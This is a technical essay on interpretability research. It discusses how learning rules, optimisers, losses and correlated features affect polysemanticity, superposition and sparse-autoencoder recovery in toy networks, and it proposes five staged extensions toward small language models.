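The toy model's hidden layer has no nonlinearity, so nothing in the architecture favours its axes, the individual hidden units, over other directions. Most of the learning rules don't favour them either. If the experimenter rotates the starting weights, plain gradient descent, predictive coding and Oja's subspace rule each produce the same trained network as before, but rotated. Evolution strategies and feedback alignment do so on average, because their random perturbations and feedback weights have no preferred direction. Of the main arms, only Adam depends on the axes, because it scales each weight's update separately. The experiment therefore can't show which learning rules produce polysemantic neurons.

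In *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (2024), Lecomte and colleagues explained how incidental polysemanticity arises in networks that have enough neurons to give each feature its own. In one of their setups, a tied toy network had a penalty on total hidden activity, which pushed each feature toward a single neuron. Each weight grew in proportion to its size, while the penalty shrank all weights by the same amount, so all but the largest weight of each feature fell to zero. Sometimes two features had their largest starting weights on the same neuron. If those weights had opposite signs, the output ReLU removed the interference and both features stayed on that neuron.

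Any two of n features share one of the m neurons in this way with probability 1/(2m), so about n²/(4m) neurons should become polysemantic. With 256 features, that is 64 neurons out of 256, or 4 out of 4,096. Experiments over this range roughly matched the formula, but each input had only one active feature. If features could be active together, opposite pairs would sometimes cancel, and separating them would reduce the loss.

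The starting biases can matter too. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022), networks that started with a negative bias developed many neurons that each responded to a single feature, without increasing the loss. Two networks trained with the same rule can therefore differ in polysemanticity, so a neuron-level comparison of rules needs the same starting weights, biases and penalties for every rule.

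The Adam optimiser appears to create preferred axes in transformers. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, studied the activity that a transformer passes from layer to layer. In theory, its coordinates should be interchangeable, but in a model with 200 million parameters, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer reached extreme values. These values remained when the researchers made the normalisation layers independent of the axes, and further tests made numerical precision an unlikely cause. They provisionally attributed the extreme values to Adam.

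Caples and Neuhaus then trained the same 12-million-parameter language model with Adam and with stochastic gradient descent with momentum. They measured excess kurtosis, which is zero for normally distributed values and large when a few coordinates dominate. It rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near zero with gradient descent. Both runs reached the same loss, though gradient descent needed about 16 times as many steps, so a difference in loss doesn't explain the result. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) provides further evidence, because a version of Adam that tracks gradients along rotated axes almost eliminated the extreme values.

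These axes are only partly meaningful. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) matched each coordinate of one language model with the most similar coordinate of another. The average correlation was 0.27, and it fell to 0.25 after a random rotation. The gap was small but appeared in all 12 pairs of models. The best possible rotation gave a much higher correlation than the original axes. In a separate comparison of models that differed only in their random seeds, the average gap grew from 0.003 before training to 0.014 after it.

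Rotation alone doesn't change an autoencoder's best possible score, but Adam's dependence on axes can also change the angles between vectors. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) trained copies of a transformer that initially computed the same function and differed only by rotations inside the attention layers. Under Adam, the copies diverged at the first step, and the products of their query and key weights ended 56% apart. Under gradient descent, they didn't diverge beyond rounding error.

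The toy model has the same symmetry, so the test is easy to repeat. The test is to train two networks on identical batches, one starting from W and the other from a rotated copy of W, with the decoder rotated to match. Plain gradient descent should give both networks the same dot products WᵀW. If Adam gives them different dot products and recovery scores, the choice of axes caused the difference.

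### Correlated and hierarchical features

Features in the running example are independent, which makes them easier to tell apart. In one small experiment with dependent features, autoencoders learned combinations of features, or "composed" features, instead of the features themselves. The toy model had two hidden units and four features in two pairs, and every input contained exactly one feature from each pair. The network represented each pair along its own line, with the two features in opposite directions. The autoencoders mostly learned the four diagonal directions between these lines, each of which combines one feature from each pair.

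Critics objected that nothing in the hidden activity identified the supposedly true directions. They were right about the version in which the two active features always had the same value, because all the activity lay on the diagonals and one latent per input described it perfectly.

The objection is weaker for the version in which the two values were independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The activity filled a square whose sides were parallel to the true directions, so the data did contain evidence of them. But the L1 penalty favours the diagonals, because perfect reconstruction needs an average total activation of 1 with the true directions and √2 × 2/3 ≈ 0.94 with the diagonals.

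For inputs with only one active feature, the penalty is instead lower for the true directions, because the diagonals need √2 times as much activation. In this setup, the true directions have the lower penalty overall once such inputs make up more than about 22% of the data. In the running example, about 40% of inputs with any active feature have exactly one, so composed features should be less of a problem. Recovery of the true directions could be worse in a language model if many of its features rarely occur alone.

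An autoencoder can recover features even when they are correlated. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found that an autoencoder with a latent for each of two correlated features learned both correctly. With only one latent, it could mix the second feature into the first, which they call hedging. The toy experiment uses 64 latents for 32 features, so it should mostly avoid hedging, but an autoencoder for a language model probably has fewer latents than there are features.

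A hierarchy among features can lower the score even when there are enough latents. Suppose a "dog" feature can be active only when "animal" is. The autoencoder can reduce its total activation by turning off the animal latent whenever a dog appears and letting the dog latent represent both, which is called absorption. If dogs make up 20% of animals, the animal latent has a recall of 0.8 and an F1 of 0.89. If the two feature directions are at right angles and equally long, the dog latent's cosine with the true dog direction is only 0.71, below the 0.90 threshold. The pair therefore scores 0.89 out of 2, although the network represents both features perfectly.

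Another type of autoencoder might avoid absorption. In *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), two standard types showed absorption on a small hierarchical dataset, while one based on matching pursuit, which selects latents one at a time, recovered every direction.

Correlations between features also change the toy network's geometry. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained toy models to reconstruct which of 10,000 common words appeared in a passage of Wikipedia. Overlap between the representations of related words could help, because "December" is evidence for "Christmas". With narrow hidden layers or weight decay, related words formed clusters instead of spreading out.

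Weight decay has this effect because the clustered arrangement needs less weight. If a network represents n features separately and relies on the ReLU to remove interference, the squared lengths of their directions add up to about n. An arrangement that keeps only the m strongest patterns of correlation needs a total of m. In the running example, these totals are 32 and 8. A rule with built-in decay, such as Kolen-Pollack learning, could therefore differ more from plain gradient descent on correlated data.

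Oja's rule could differ less from backpropagation when features are correlated. Prieto and colleagues trained a network on 12 features with a circular pattern of correlations. With fewer than six hidden units, it learned the same arrangement as a purely linear network. Oja's rule has the same end point as the linear network because both learn the strongest patterns of correlation, so it might match backpropagation there instead of producing a random projection.

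Correlated data can also make networks more alike. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) compared the cosines between class directions in networks trained from different seeds. With 30 classes and 10 hidden units, agreement was 0.17 for uncorrelated inputs and 0.88 when correlations linked all inputs. Independent features constrain the arrangement less, so the toy experiment could exaggerate how much the learning rule affects it.

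### A network that computes nothing

The toy network only stores features and reads them back. Computing new features in superposition takes more neurons than storing them. Adler and Shavit proved in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that a network able to perform any task from certain families, such as computing any chosen list of pairwise ANDs, needs at least about √(m′ log m′) neurons for m′ outputs. Storing the outputs can take as few as log m′ dimensions if only a fixed number are active at once. A toy result could therefore suggest that a layer can store many more features than it can compute.

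Early evidence that small networks learn to compute in superposition did not hold up. Shi and colleagues describe a model by Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) whose task was to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse inputs using 50 ReLU neurons. The model's loss was lower than that of a network that handled 50 inputs perfectly and ignored the rest, which suggested that it computed more functions than it had neurons.

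Bhagat and colleagues then showed that a fixed random embedding and a connection around the neurons had in effect changed the target to ReLU(x) + Mx, where M mixed the inputs. When they set M to zero, the advantage disappeared. The network had lowered its loss by fitting Mx, and it probably didn't compute in superposition.

In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the mixing and changed the loss. The network still learned only half of the 100 functions with the usual squared error, but it learned all of them about equally well with the fourth power of the error. Its fourth-power loss was about 1/28 of the loss from handling only half the inputs. Exponents of 2.5, 3, 6 and 8 also spread the error evenly.

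A fourth-power loss penalises large errors more heavily than a squared loss does. Suppose one network has an error of 1 on 50 outputs and none on the other 50, while a second has an error of 0.71 on all 100. The squared errors add up to about 50 for both networks, but the fourth powers add up to 50 for the first and about 25 for the second. The fourth-power loss therefore favours sharing neurons among all the functions.

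Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also worked out how the network computes its outputs. Each input activates its own set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 sets. When they moved one input's activation values onto another input's neurons, the largest output always belonged to the second input. The outputs were systematically too small, which limits interference.

This dependence on the loss can hide differences between learning rules. If every rule learns only half the functions under squared error, the experimenter might conclude that the choice of rule doesn't affect superposition, when squared error had prevented superposition under every rule. The rules might differ under the fourth-power loss.

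Some rules also change the loss that a network effectively minimises. Predictive coding with β = 1 gives some output errors less weight than others, and an evolution strategy adds a penalty on curvature. If such a rule changes recovery, the cause could be its effective loss rather than the way it sends errors back. Training every arm under both losses would help separate these explanations. If switching the loss changes recovery more than switching the rule, any conclusion about the rule needs to specify the loss.

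Each combination of learning rule and loss needs separate tuning. At an error of 0.1, the error signal is 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 for the squared loss but only 4 × 0.1³ = 0.004 for the fourth power. The smaller signal would slow plain gradient descent and feedback alignment much more than the evolution strategy, which rescales its scores at every step.

Other tasks lead to other solutions. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, trained small networks by gradient descent to evaluate logical formulas and found that inputs that had to be combined shared sets of neurons. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained a network to compute the AND of every pair of inputs and found dense circuits. The AND task still needs an untrained control because, according to Shi and colleagues, Hänni and colleagues proved in *Mathematical Models of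 Computation in Superposition* that suitable random networks already make all these ANDs readable.

### Five extensions, in order

Each step below adds something that the toy model lacks. The first three keep the features known.

1. Correlated features. *Do differences between rules survive when the data favour a particular geometry?* Start with correlated pairs, then add a hierarchy, for which the generator by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso has adjustable settings. The Wikipedia word data would come last. The perfect-dictionary control shows whether absorption or the network's geometry is to blame for a low score.

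2. A hidden nonlinearity. *Does the rule affect how closely single neurons match features?* Replace Wx with ReLU(Wx + c), where c is a list of hidden biases. Record how well each feature correlates with its best-matching neuron, then repeat the measurement after a random rotation of the hidden activity. Some networks should have more neurons than features, to test for incidental polysemanticity. The biases now affect the autoencoder's input, so W alone no longer determines recovery.

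3. A computed output. *Which rules can find a solution that shares neurons among functions?* Use the task with 100 inputs and 50 neurons, without the mixing, under both the squared and the fourth-power loss. Besides recovery, record a loss profile with one error per function.

4. Several layers. *Does the gap between local rules and backpropagation grow with depth?* Train networks with two, four and eight hidden layers on nested logical formulas, and score every layer. The experimenter knows which intermediate results would solve the task, but a network may solve it another way. A missing feature is therefore weaker evidence against the autoencoder, and changing the latents to see how the output responds becomes more important. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim list superposition across several layers as an open question.

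5. A small language model trained without backpropagation. *Do the earlier patterns appear when the features are unknown?* Train the model from random weights instead of fine-tuning an existing one. It needs a counterpart trained by backpropagation to the same loss, as well as an untrained control. The only available recovery scores are indirect, so the earlier steps should establish which of them track true recovery. The 12-million-parameter model of Caples and Neuhaus is a suitable size, because training it with Adam takes less than 15 minutes on one graphics card. Other rules could take much longer.

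If a difference between rules disappears at one step, whatever was added at that step is the first place to look for the reason. Going straight from the toy model to a language model would make the reason harder to find, because many things would change at once.

### Which results would carry over

Elhage and colleagues expected superposition and the mixture of monosemantic and polysemantic neurons to appear in real networks, but they were much less sure about the geometry and the learning dynamics. The same caution applies to this experiment's results.

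| Result in the toy model | Likely to carry over? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An evolution strategy's noise stretches the hidden space | Yes, where two matrices act only through their product | Attention layers have such pairs |
| Autoencoder settings affect recovery more than the rule does | Probably | Without known features, good settings are harder to choose |
| A rule improves recovery by separating close directions | Less so in wide layers | Random directions overlap much less there |
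| Feedback alignment nearly matches backpropagation | No | Deep networks make it much harder to send useful errors back |
| Oja's rule produces a random projection | No | This requires features that are uncorrelated and have equal variance |
| All rules give equal recovery | Uncertain | Discovering features, computing with them and depth could each separate the rules |

The result in the first row would carry over best to larger networks because the experimenter can identify its cause and look for the same cause there. A ranking of the rules by recovery score would be much less reliable, since a change in width, depth, data or loss could reorder it.

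Toy models are still the best place to start, because it is rarely possible to test an explanation as directly in a larger network. In the dispute over compressed computation, for example, other researchers could test the first interpretation by setting one term of the target to zero.
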